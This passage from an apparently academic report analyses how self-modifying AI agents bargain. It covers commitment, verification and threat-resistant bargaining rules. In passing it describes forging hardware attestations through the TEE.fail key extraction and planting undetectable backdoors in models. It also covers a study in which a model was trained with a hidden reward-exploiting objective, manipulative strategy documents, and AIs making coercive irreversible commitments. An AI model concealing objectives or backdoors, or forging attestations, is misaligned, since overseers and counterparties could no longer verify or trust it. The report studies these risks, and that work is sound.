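| **Mirror** | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share unconditionally | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.4 |

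Only Generous shared with Selfish. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, respectively. When Mirror meets itself, its rule allows either sharing or taking. Löb's theorem settles this kind of question for DUPOC, but here the outcome depended on the language model, which chose sharing.

The results again depended on the starting point. Glass simulated strong selection starting from 2,000 random mixes of strategies. In about 80% of them, the Cooperation coalition did well and Generous nearly died out. In the rest, Chivalry did well and Generous survived under its protection.

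These results are encouraging for programs that punish, but punishment is easier in Glass's game than in the demand game, because a dictator gains by taking from a selfish player, while a bargainer who holds out against a committed High demand gives up 40. Strategies in plain English are also open to manipulation. A reader responding to the original call for entries, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, predicted that the most successful documents would get the model reading them to favour their authors, whatever the other document said.

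Other work uses language models to read opponents' code in similar ways. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's program, so that an agent can respond to code without a formal proof. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a model repeatedly revises a program to beat a fixed opponent. The model gets either no information about the opponent's code, a reconstruction based on the opponent's behaviour, or the actual code. Comparing these conditions can show how much reading an opponent helps, but the opponent never reads the model's program or changes its own.

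None of these experiments tested strategic self-modification. In Glass's analysis, authors differ in how much they care about their own payoff and everyone's welfare, but their preferences are fixed. A direct test would let an agent rewrite its objective, show the new objective to an opponent that can respond, and score the result by the original objective.

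## Imperfect verification and incompatible commitments

In Glass's game and the other experiments with language models, the researchers gave the agents their opponents' real code or strategies. Outside an experiment, agents would have to check for themselves whether the code they read is the code they will face. The theory of program games mostly assumes that they can. If they can't, self-modification is much less attractive, because the other side may doubt the change, misread it or see it too late.

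### What an inspector has to check

Suppose an agent claims to have rewritten itself to refuse less than $80 of the $100. The other side needs to know that the code it was shown is the code that is running. The usual tool is remote attestation, in which a chip measures the software on a machine and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner shouldn't be able to extract. This is weakest when the agent under inspection, or its principal, controls the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys, including some used to sign attestations, from current Intel and AMD systems. Anyone with such a signing key can forge an attestation for software that isn't running. The two agents could instead run on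 hardware that neither controls, but then both have to trust whoever controls it.

Genuine code may still contain a hidden switch that restores the old preferences on a certain date or after a secret signal. An inspector may be able to prove there is no such switch if the program is short and was written to be checked. Neural networks are much harder to check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a switch that nobody can feasibly find by querying the model. For some simple kinds of network, even an inspector who sees every weight can't find it.

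In the examples so far, the utility function has been a readable part of the code. A language model has no such part, so an inspector has to infer its preferences from its behaviour and weights. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the models that scored it, and asked four teams to investigate. Only the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. This is encouraging, but a bargainer may refuse to share its training data. The other side also needs more than a general description of what the agent wants, because it has to know whether the agent would walk away from $70.

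The agent may also have an unchanged copy elsewhere, or build a successor with its old preferences. An inspector can't rule this out by reading the agent's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests in an April 2026 agenda that AIs might make commitments by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. A small subagent is easier to inspect than the system that created it, but its instructions don't bind its creator. The arrangement is most convincing if only the subagent can release whatever the parties are bargaining over, because then other copies of the agent can't undo the deal.

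The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers what happens if agents can't verify each other's counterfactual behaviour, meaning how a commitment would have responded to commitments that nobody made. Conditional commitments depend on this verification. Seeing a program demand Low against an opponent that also demands Low doesn't show whether it would have punished a demand for High.

### How often the other side must see the change

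A change can still benefit the agent that makes it if the other side only sometimes sees it. In the two-firm market, suppose that agent 2 sees agent 1's change with probability v and otherwise assumes that agent 1 cares only about profit, and that agent 1 learns whether agent 2 has seen the change before setting its output. The best amount for agent 1 to add to the value it places on each unit sold is 24v/(9 − v). This is 3 if agent 2 always sees the change, about 1.4 if it sees it half the time, and about 0.27 if it sees it one time in ten. Firm 1's average gain is 2 if agent 2 always sees the change and about 0.47 if it sees it half the time.

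Self-modification is riskier in the demand game because a small change has no effect. Suppose the other side is set to demand High, and an unchanged agent would yield and get 40. An agent that makes itself unable to yield gets 60 if the other side notices and backs down, and nothing otherwise. The change raises the agent's expected payoff only if the other side notices more than two-thirds of the time.

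Economists have also studied which preferences survive in a population when players can't always see each other's preferences. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) match players at random to play a game. Each player acts on its own preferences, and preferences spread when they bring higher true payoffs. The results depend on how often players see their opponents' preferences.

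If they always see them, a stable outcome must be efficient, in the sense that players couldn't all earn more by all switching to some other strategy. In the demand game, this means that everyone demands Low and gets 50. (Herold and Kuzmics found that worse outcomes could also be stable, but they let players' preferences depend on their opponents' preferences.)

If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs. It is then no longer stable for everyone to demand Low, because a player could switch to High without others knowing its preferences. With a single population and no way to tell the two sides apart, the only remaining equilibrium is for both players to randomise, and they earn slightly less.

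For outcomes in which nobody randomises, these conclusions mostly hold when players almost always or almost never see each other's preferences. The exception concerns strict equilibria, in which a player who switches alone does strictly worse. They are all stable when preferences are completely hidden, but an inefficient one can become unstable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences.

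Verification could matter even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose two players earn 2 each if they both choose A, 1 each if they both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone currently chooses B. A few newcomers also choose B, except in the rare meetings where two of them recognise each other, when they choose A. They do better than everyone else in those meetings and equally well in the rest, so they spread. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal of an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable however often players receive it. Occasional conclusive inspections may therefore have more effect than frequent inspections that reveal very little.

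### Misreading a demand

Poor observation can cause conflict even when both sides know each other's preferences. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant who takes a share of a pie and can try to take more than all of it. A responder sees only roughly how much was claimed, then either accepts the claim or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing.

The responder has to reject claims that look too big. If it accepted every claim, the claimant would take more than the whole pie, and the responder would do better to fight. In the best equilibrium for both sides, the claimant claims exactly the whole pie, and the responder accepts if its reading of the claim is below a cutoff. Sometimes an error pushes the reading above the cutoff and causes a conflict that neither side wanted. If the pie is $100 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation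 of $10, this happens about 4.5% of the time. With a standard deviation of $50, the figure is about 30%. The claimant can't prevent these conflicts by announcing that its claim is modest, because it would say so whatever it had claimed.

Wolitzky also considers a version in which the two sides take turns making claims. Each side does better when the other reads its claims precisely and when it reads the other's claims poorly. An agent would therefore have a reason to write clear code and to be bad at reading other agents' code, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on mutual inspection.

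When the parties bargain repeatedly, the responder can deter greedy claims if the claimant also sees the responder's reading, so that both know when a claim counts as too greedy. If only the responder sees it, deterrence may be impossible. If a rejection leads to permanent conflict, even a small risk of misreading in each round makes the probability that the parties are in conflict approach 1 over time.

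### Committing before looking

Even perfect inspection can't prevent a clash if both agents have already committed to demanding High. Suppose each agent in the demand game decides whether to rewrite itself to demand High before it can see what the other has done. If the other agent demands High with probability q, demanding Low gives an average of 50(1 − q) + 40q, and demanding High gives 60(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.2, which is the equilibrium from the start of the report. Both agents then demand High 4% of the time, and each gets 48 on average.

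The outcome is much worse when there is more to gain from being the tough one. If the party that demands High against Low gets h dollars and the other gets 100 − h, the same calculation gives

q = (h − 50)/50

The agents clash with probability q², and each expects h(100 − h)/50.

| Split when only one side demands High | Chance that each demands High | Chance of conflict | Average payoff for each |
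|---|---|---|---|
| **60–40** | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| **75–25** | 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 |
| **90–10** | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

With a 90–10 split, an agent that yields to a High demand gets only 10, so it has little to lose by risking a clash. On average, the two agents destroy almost two-thirds of the money, even though each knows exactly what the other wants.

Better inspection may at first make these clashes more common. Suppose that with probability v, one of the two agents, chosen with equal probability, sees the other's choice before making its own. It yields if its opponent has committed to High, and commits to High itself if its opponent is uncommitted. Otherwise, both agents choose blindly. An agent that can't see its opponent's choice doesn't know whether its opponent will see its own.

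In the 60–40 game, an agent gets 60 if its opponent sees that it has committed to High, but only 40 if its opponent sees that it hasn't committed. The chance of being seen therefore makes agents more willing to commit to High without seeing their opponent. The probability that an agent who can't see its opponent demands High rises with v as 0.2/(1 − v), until it reaches 1. In the 90–10 game, it rises as 0.8/(1 − v), up to the same limit.

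| Chance that one agent sees the other in time | Conflict in the 60–40 game | Conflict in the 90–10 game |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 4% | 64% |
| **20%** | 5% | 80% |
| **50%** | 8% | 50% |
| **80%** | 20% | 20% |
| **95%** | 5% | 5% |

In the 60–40 game, inspection makes conflict less common only if one agent sees the other in time in more than 96% of cases. The main assumption is that an agent yields when it sees a committed opponent. If agents answered a visible High with High often enough, as some of the programs in the previous section do, being seen would no longer be an advantage.

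### Two-sided commitment as a cause of disagreement

Schelling argued informally that bargainers could reach an impasse because both had tried to commit. Crawford (1982) turned this into a formal model, which Dutta (2011) explains and simplifies in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*. Two bargainers choose their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each learns its own penalty for backing down, but not the other's. Each then decides whether to back down or stick to its demand, and if both stick, they get nothing.

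In Dutta's version, backing down is free with probability 1 − q and prohibitively expensive with probability q. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which both bargainers demand a share of (1 + q)/2 and back down only if it is free, so they clash with probability q². If q is 0.2, each demands 60% of the money, they clash 4% of the time, and each expects 48% of the money. If q is 0.8, each demands 90%, they clash 64% of the time, and each expects 18%. These are the same figures as in the demand game, but here neither bargainer randomises, and chance determines whether each one gets stuck.

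Crawford found that if the probability q that a commitment holds is low enough, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement, while agreement without any risk is typically possible if q is high. In Dutta's version, disagreement is unavoidable whenever q is below one half.

To see why, suppose two bargainers plan to demand half of $100 each, and one considers asking for $60 instead. If q is 0.2, both get stuck only 4% of the time. The greedier bargainer loses $50 in those cases, which costs it $2 on average. It gains $10 when it is stuck and the other isn't (16% of the time), and $5 when both can back down and they split the difference (64% of the time). Its average payoff rises from $50 to $52.80, so the even split is not an equilibrium. If q is 0.8, asking for $60 costs an average of $32 and gains less than $2. Commitments that nearly always hold can therefore keep both sides'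 demands modest, but they don't guarantee it, because both demanding 90% is also an equilibrium.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, find that when commitments are irrevocable and cheap, the bargainers disagree with high probability in the only symmetric equilibrium. There are also two equilibria in which neither party randomises, and in each of them one party gets everything.

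An agent that can commit itself by editing a line of code can do so cheaply, and cheap commitments make clashes more likely. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and committing to demand all of it costs $1. Two uncommitted agents split the money evenly, and two committed agents get nothing. If the other agent commits with probability p, committing brings an average of 100(1 − p) − 1 dollars, and not committing brings 50(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.98. Both agents then commit at once 96% of the time, and each expects to end up with $1. If committing cost $20 instead, p would be 0.6 and they would clash only 36% of the time.

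In the 2008 version of their model, Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitment attempts fail at random. Waiting is no longer a good response to an opponent that is trying to commit, because the opponent may fail. If attempts are free and succeed 90% of the time, an agent facing such an opponent expects $5 if it waits and $9.50 if it also tries to commit. Both agents therefore try to claim everything, and their commitments conflict 81% of the time.

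Dutta objects that in this model, a bargainer whose attempt at commitment fails must back down, whatever the other side does. If both sides find that they can back down at little cost, each would rather hold firm while the other gives in. Dutta also shows that disagreement can disappear if the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and both sides learn each other's costs almost exactly. A bigger demand then has a further drawback, because it leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding and so makes the opponent's own commitment more likely to hold. This drawback is enough to rule out disagreement in equilibrium if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are sufficiently likely.

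If an agent rewrites itself to add a moderate penalty for yielding, the other side can still make it an offer good enough to accept. An agent that rules out yielding altogether is closer to the agents in models where disagreement is common.

People who can commit have demanded less than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one treatment, responders could first bind themselves to reject anything below an amount they chose. A selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, but most asked for about half or slightly more.

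When both people could commit at the same time, the responders' commitments clustered even more tightly around an even split, and proposers also committed to half. In the later rounds of both treatments, pairs lost almost no money to disagreement, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost some. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this. The participants also shared an obvious idea of a fair division, which agents with different goals and measures of value may not have.

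### Commitment races

If the first agent to commit gets the larger share, each has a reason to commit as early as possible. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead capable AI systems to make disastrous commitments before they have thought them through. The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation. When two such agents bargain, each can do well by committing first.

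The advantage of committing "first" goes to the agent whose commitment the other knows about when it chooses, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. If one agent can predict what another will commit to next year, it may give way to a commitment that doesn't exist yet. An agent that learns too much about its rivals may therefore find that its best option is to yield to them. This gives it a reason to commit before it learns about them, even though all the agents would do better if they learned more about each other first. Kokotajlo adds that adopting updateless decision theory amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents also have a reason to adopt it early.

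Agents can also clash without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to resist and punish bullying. One counts any demand above what Nash's rule allows as bullying, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Years later they meet and go to war. A small disagreement could cause such a war. When an agent with square-root utility and an agent with linear utility divide $100, the two rules differ by less than $5, but if each agent insists on the rule that favours it, they lose the whole $100.

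Serious threats and costly fights are rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be rare among AIs, which can bind themselves much more easily by altering their code. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. Even people fight each other when nobody is there to enforce order. Kokotajlo also doubts that an agent foolish enough to commit too early would be too foolish to do much harm. However, Kokotajlo does not predict disaster and describes the post's claims as "weakly held".

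A stronger reply is that capable agents would anticipate the race and refuse to reward whoever wins it. Suppose some stubborn agents answer a committed High demand with High but otherwise split the money evenly, while the rest give in to the demand. By the arithmetic used for the milder punishment in the previous section, committing stops being profitable once more than one agent in six is stubborn. In the 90–10 game, the threshold is four in nine. A minority of stubborn but fair agents could therefore stop the race, provided the others know about them.

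But as with threats, stubbornness can't deter an agent that commits blindly. Like the stubborn fair agent, it may commit because it would lose bargaining power if it adapted. The fair agents also need to agree on what counts as fair. Shared norms could solve that problem, as they seem to have done in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, and AI systems that learn from people may pick up some of those norms.

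Agents might also put off thinking about what their rivals will commit to until they have worked out a good general policy for bargaining. This would avoid some hasty commitments, but each agent would still worry that a less patient rival had already locked in its demand. There isn't yet much evidence about whether real systems would wait or commit early. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems.

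The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same. Each could instead make its commitment revocable by promising to drop its demand if it discovers that the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI may keep its commitment unconditional because it expects its rival to read such a promise and exploit it with a high demand.

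The promise changes little in the demand game. Suppose two agents with revocable demands both back down when they clash and split the $100 evenly. If only one demand is revocable, that agent backs down and gets $40, while the firm agent gets $60. If both demands are firm, neither agent gets anything. These are the original payoffs, with "revocable" in place of Low and "firm" in place of High. If the agents must choose before seeing each other's choice, each again chooses a firm demand one time in five in the symmetric equilibrium.

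An agent could do better with a conditional promise like DUPOC's, to back down only if the other side's demand is also revocable. But each agent would then have to verify that the other's promise was real, including what the other would do if their demands clashed.

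## Bargaining rules designed to remove the reward for changing

Holding firm against an opponent that has already changed itself leaves both sides worse off. Agents could instead agree on a bargaining rule under which no agent benefits from changing itself. Wei Dai asked for such a rule in 2009, in a LessWrong forum discussion about how AIs that know each other's source code should divide the gains from cooperation. These AIs could modify themselves, so Dai wanted to ensure that no player could get a better outcome by modifying its utility function beforehand.

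### Building the changes into the rule

Dai thought it was easy to construct a bargaining rule that gives players no reason to modify themselves. The construction starts with any rule, such as Nash's, and works out how each player would want to modify its utility function under it. The new rule's outcome is the one the old rule gives for the modified functions. Players should have nothing to gain by modifying themselves under the new rule, because its outcome already takes their best changes into account. Dai accepted that the new rule might lack some attractive properties of the old one, but argued that the old rule never really had those properties if its users could modify themselves first.

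Another participant, cousin_it, replied that the best change for one player depends on how the others change. This matters in the earlier example, where outcomes A, B and C gave players 1 and 2 payoffs of (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10), and disagreement gave both 0. If both players choose their changes at the same time, Nash's rule then picks a deal, and lotteries aren't available, this modification game has an equilibrium at each of the three outcomes.

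| Outcome | Player 1's change | Player 2's change |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Prefers no deal to B or C | None |
| **B** | Prefers no deal to A or C | Prefers no deal to A or B's other rival, C |
| **C** | None | Prefers no deal to A or B |

In the equilibrium at A, for example, player 2 can only choose between A and no deal, so it has no reason to change. At B, each player has ruled out everything else, so neither can get anything better alone. (If the rule can pick lotteries, these equilibria are only approximate. A player 1 that values B and C at −990 would still accept a 1% chance of C, and player 2 could gain up to 0.08 by exploiting this.)

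Dai's rule would therefore still have to choose between A, B and C, which is the problem the players started with. A designer might choose B because it treats them equally. But player 1 could gain by changing its preferences before anyone applies the new rule. If it really comes to prefer no deal to B or C, it would block either one, so neither is still an equilibrium. That leaves only A for the new rule to pick, and player 1 gets 10 instead of 7.

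The construction fails here because the rule works out both players' modifications from both players' preferences. When player 1 changes, the rule also revises what it does on player 2's behalf. The construction works when each player has a best modification that doesn't depend on the other player. Crawford and Varian found such a case, in which both parties do best to declare themselves risk-neutral. A rule that treats everyone as risk-neutral always divides the money evenly, so nobody gains by changing their attitude to risk, but this result doesn't cover other kinds of change.

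### Bargaining by original preferences

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov compared some utility functions to unfair coins. An AI can adapt its utility function to its environment, but Nesov suggested that it also has a "prior" utility, which covers all the environments it might have faced and explains why it chose its current function for its actual environment. The remark is brief and leaves a lot undefined. The simplest way to develop it is to apply the bargaining rule to the preferences each agent had before any strategic change.

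This works smoothly for an agent that switches from square-root to linear utility to get half the money instead of a third. The other side still offers a third, and the changed agent accepts because it prefers that to nothing, so it doesn't gain from switching.

The case is harder when player 1 has changed to prefer no deal to B. The rule still picks B because it uses player 1's original preferences, so player 1 walks away. Player 1 doesn't benefit from the change, because it gets 0 instead of 7, but player 2 also loses the 2 it could have had from A. As with the conditional programs that punish a changed opponent, player 2 has to accept a loss to make the policy work.

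In this example, player 2 usually does better by bargaining according to original preferences, even though it gets nothing from opponents who changed anyway. Suppose a fraction c of opponents have made this change regardless of how others respond, and the rest change only if they gain from it. If player 2 always gives in, every opponent changes and player 2 gets 2 each time. If player 2 bargains by original preferences, it averages 7(1 − c), which is more than 2 when c is below 5/7.

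Besides verifying its opponent's current code, an agent that bargains this way needs a record of the opponent's earlier utility function and evidence that nobody has altered the record. Even that isn't enough if a designer built the opponent to be a tough bargainer. The opponent's preferences have never changed, but the designer chose them for the same strategic reason. The relevant preferences are then the designer's, and the designer may be a company with no single utility function. It is also unclear how far back to trace preferences. If Frank is right that people's tastes developed partly because they help with commitment, some human preferences would fail the same test.

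Armstrong recommends a similar inspection in *Lying in negotiations*. An agent can look at the other side's code, history and reactions to find out what the other side really values. It can also refuse to trade with anyone who makes this difficult, or offer them only deals that a liar can't exploit. This policy gives agents a reason to keep good records, but it also shuts out honest agents that have lost theirs or have reasons for secrecy.

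Even with a complete history, an agent shouldn't ignore every change. Suppose player 1's designers find that they set its value for C to 2 by mistake, and correct it to 9. Nash's rule still picks B if it uses the old preferences, and B is worth 7 to each player. But C is now worth 9 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, so ignoring the correction would leave both worse off.

One test is whether the agent would have made the change if it had expected everyone else to ignore it. An agent that corrects a mistake passes, while one that makes itself hate modest deals to win better ones fails. But the test depends on motives, which may be mixed. An agent could also change itself through a process that looks innocent, such as choosing to learn from experiences likely to make it stubborn.

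The same difficulty comes up in the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024). A driver should swerve for a rolling boulder, just as the target in the flood example should build the barrier. One reader objects that agents then have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that the driver shouldn't swerve for a boulder that someone created to make drivers swerve, and another reader adds that the driver's real opponent is whoever sent it. This principle is reasonable, but to apply it the driver has to find out where the boulder came from.

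### Strategy-proof rules

A strategy-proof rule would make this investigation unnecessary. Let f(u, v) be the outcome when one party declares the utility function u and the other declares v. The rule is strategy-proof if, for a party whose true utility function is u,

u(f(u, v)) ≥ u(f(u′, v))

for every false declaration u′ and every v, and the same holds for the other party.

If the party really changes its utility function to u′ and declares it, the outcome is f(u′, v). The same inequality shows that the party is no better off, as measured by its original utility function u. The other side has no reason to change its own declaration in response, because honesty is its best policy whatever the first party declares. Under a weaker rule, where honesty is the best reply only to honesty, a visible change could lead the other side to declare something different.

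The rule must also settle everything for the argument to hold. If an agent can reject the result, make threats beforehand or influence what others do afterwards, it may still gain from a real change.

Very few rules are strategy-proof. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use each person's ranking of the options to set the probability of each option. He proved that every strategy-proof rule of this type is a probability mixture of unilateral schemes, in which only one person can affect the outcome, and duple schemes, in which the outcome always comes from a fixed pair of options.

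A further reasonable requirement is unanimity, which means that the rule picks an option if it is everyone's favourite. With three or more options, this leaves only random dictatorships, in which each person has a fixed chance of becoming the dictator and the dictator's favourite wins. Nobody has a reason to lie, because the dictator gets their favourite by reporting it truthfully and the other people's reports don't affect the outcome.

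Gibbard's rules use only rankings, but Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper that a rule can't do better by also using the strength of people's preferences. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, assuming that each person has a single favourite. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) reports that if ties are allowed, the only reasonable strategy-proof rules are still weak forms of random dictatorship.

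Dutta and colleagues did find that other strategy-proof rules exist if any two options that differ in utility must differ by at least some minimum amount. But if a sequence of such rules converges as that minimum shrinks towards zero, its limit is a random dictatorship. The limited precision with which software stores numbers may therefore not offer a way out.

In the three-outcome example, a fair random dictatorship is a coin toss. Player 1 picks A if it wins and player 2 picks C if it wins, so each averages 6 instead of the 7 it would get at B. The loss can be much larger. If B were worth 9 to both players, the toss would still give each an average of 6. Dutta and colleagues describe a group of 1,000 people who each have a different favourite but all rank the same option second, which a random dictatorship would never pick.

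The players might try to avoid the loss by agreeing before the toss that the winner will pick B. But then they are bargaining again, and each has a reason to change itself before the bargaining starts. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) points out that either player could also threaten to be a worse dictator unless the other promises to be a better one.

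The result of the toss must also be binding. Suppose each player can walk away, and player 1 has changed itself to prefer no deal to B or C. If player 2 wins the toss, A is the best outcome it can get player 1 to accept. Player 1 therefore gets 10 whoever wins, and the change raises its payoff by 4.

Some duple schemes still work when players can walk away. Suppose the rule offers only B, and either player can refuse it. Two unchanged players get 7 each, and a player that has changed itself to reject B gets nothing. Shops that refuse to haggle use a similar method. However, someone has to choose B without relying on what the players say they want. The rule fails the unanimity requirement because it would offer B even if both players preferred another deal. A fixed offer works well when there is an obvious deal to fix, but otherwise it may waste most of the gains from trade.

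Armstrong concludes that the more gains from trade a bargaining rule allows, the more a liar can exploit it. He suggests hiding one's preferences or using the same rule with many different partners. A liar then can't tailor a false utility function to one known opponent, and actually changing one's utility function should become riskier for the same reason.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

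Armstrong's argument in *In the Pareto world liars prosper* applies to rules that are symmetric and always efficient, so it does not apply to random dictatorship, which gives up efficiency. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky proposed a rule meant to give up less. Under this rule, an agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. If the fair deal gives each side 12, the agent can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, but not 11 and 13. The other side then has no reason to exaggerate what it considers fair.

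Armstrong replied with a variation in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one thinks it should get $6 while the other favours an even split. The first gets $5, the second gets $4, and they lose only $1. Neither can raise its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness. But each can lower the other's payoff without lowering its own, and readers pointed out that this makes threats possible.

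Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, applies the idea to a game in which a proposer offers a division of $10 and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who accepts every offer gives the proposer a reason to keep almost all the money, while one who rejects every unfair offer gets nothing even when the two disagree by only a few cents about what is fair. Yudkowsky suggests accepting unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them.

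If $5 each is fair and the proposer asks to keep $6, the responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. As with the milder punishment in the demand game, the proposer then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an even split. The responder averages about $3.33, while rejecting outright would leave it with nothing. The table compares this policy with the behaviour of people in a study that *Ultimatum Game* cites.

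| Amount the proposer keeps | How often Yudkowsky's responder accepts | How often people accept | Proposer's average when facing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| **$6** | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| **$7** | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| **$8** | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| **$9** | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish very unfair offers much more harshly than they need to, possibly because some responders are too lenient. If most people accept a $7–$3 split 70% of the time, a proposer who tries it averages $4.90. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90% of the time, the proposer's average rises above the $5 from an even split, and the others have to refuse more often to deter the unfair offer.

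The policy also limits what a greedy responder can get. Yudkowsky suggests that a proposer facing a responder who accepts only $9 could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then averages $4.50, less than it would get by accepting an even split. Yudkowsky presents this as an informal suggestion, and nobody had derived it from a formal theory of rational choice.

The policy is also hard to extend to several rounds of offers. A proposer could first try to keep $9, which the responder accepts with a probability of just under 5/9, and offer an even split if refused. It would average about $7.20. The responder could prevent this by rejecting all later offers, but would then miss deals with proposers who had honestly reconsidered. Another objection, from a comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, is that a proposer may have fixed its offer before learning the responder's policy.

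The most important objection for self-modifying agents is that the right probability depends on the proposer's utility function. The responder has to choose p so that

p × u(6) + (1 − p) × u(0) < u(5)

To deter a proposer with linear utility from trying to keep $6, the probability p that it succeeds must be below 83%. For one with square-root utility, p can be as high as 91%, because a smaller risk of getting nothing is enough to deter a risk-averse proposer. A linear proposer that pretends to be risk-averse can therefore keep $6 about 91% of the time and average $5.48.

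A real change in the proposer's preferences can defeat the calculation. Suppose the proposer rewrites itself to prefer no deal to keeping $5. It would then rather be refused for certain than split the money fairly, so no value of p will persuade it to be fair. If the responder concludes that the only possible deals are those in which the proposer keeps $6 or more, and accepts one, the proposer has gained by rewriting itself.

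The policy still works if the responder calculates p from the proposer's original preferences. The changed proposer still demands $6 and gets it slightly less than five-sixths of the time. By its original preferences, it would have done better not to change.

Probabilistic refusal still requires knowing an opponent's history, but it reduces what player 2 can lose when it bargains according to original preferences. When player 1 will accept only A, player 2 can agree to A with a probability just under 7/10. Player 1 then averages slightly less than the 7 it would have got from B, and player 2 averages about 1.4 instead of the 0 it gets by always refusing. Player 2 does better this way than by always giving in, as long as fewer than about 89% of its opponents changed blindly. The threshold is 71% if it always refuses.

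Yudkowsky also distinguishes a designed opponent from a feature of the environment. If a robot's code rejects every offer below $9, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, because someone may have built the robot to exploit proposers who give in.

### The ROSE value and threats

A bargaining rule can also encourage agents to acquire new ways of hurting each other. Suppose one agent runs a factory upstream of another agent's fishery. The factory can filter its waste, leave it unfiltered or poison the river. The agents can pay each other.

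| | Fishery's payoff | Factory's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter the waste** | 10 | 2 |
| **Leave it unfiltered** | 3 | 5 |
| **Poison the river** | −20 | 4 |

Filtering produces the largest total, 12, so the agents should agree on it and then settle how much the fishery pays. Under an existing rule called the CoCo value (short for cooperative-competitive), the factory gets half the total plus half of the largest lead it could gain over the fishery in a fight. Without the poison, its largest lead is 2 and it gets 7. With the poison, an option it would never want to use, its largest lead is 24 and it gets 18, which leaves the fishery with −6.

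In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the LessWrong writer Diffractor traces this problem to the axiom that having more options never lowers a player's payoff. The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with certain others, and Diffractor argues that a threat-resistant rule must give this one up. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Fitting a wheel gives the driver another option, but the opponent can now demand that the driver sometimes swerve.

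Diffractor's first alternative was to evenly split the gains over a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. The factory's fallback is then to leave its waste unfiltered, and it gets 7 whether or not it has the poison. But a reader noted that this gives agents an additional reason to change their preferences before bargaining. If the factory's agent came to value poisoning the river at 6 instead of 4, poisoning would become its fallback, and its payoff would rise from 7 to 19.

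In September 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players, it averages the results of two imaginary negotiations, one with each player going first. The first player chooses an action and assumes that the other will respond selfishly unless paid. It then pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff. The second player can offer an even better joint plan, but it must leave the first player with at least as much as before, and it keeps the rest. If T is the largest possible total and S₁ and S₂ are the most that players 1 and 2 can extract by going first, player 1's ROSE value is

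T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2

In the river example, only the factory has a choice to make. The fishery can extract 7, because it has to leave the factory the 5 that the factory could get on its own, and the factory can extract 5. The ROSE value therefore gives the fishery 7 and the factory 5. The poison makes no difference, because the factory wouldn't use it if it considered only its own payoff.

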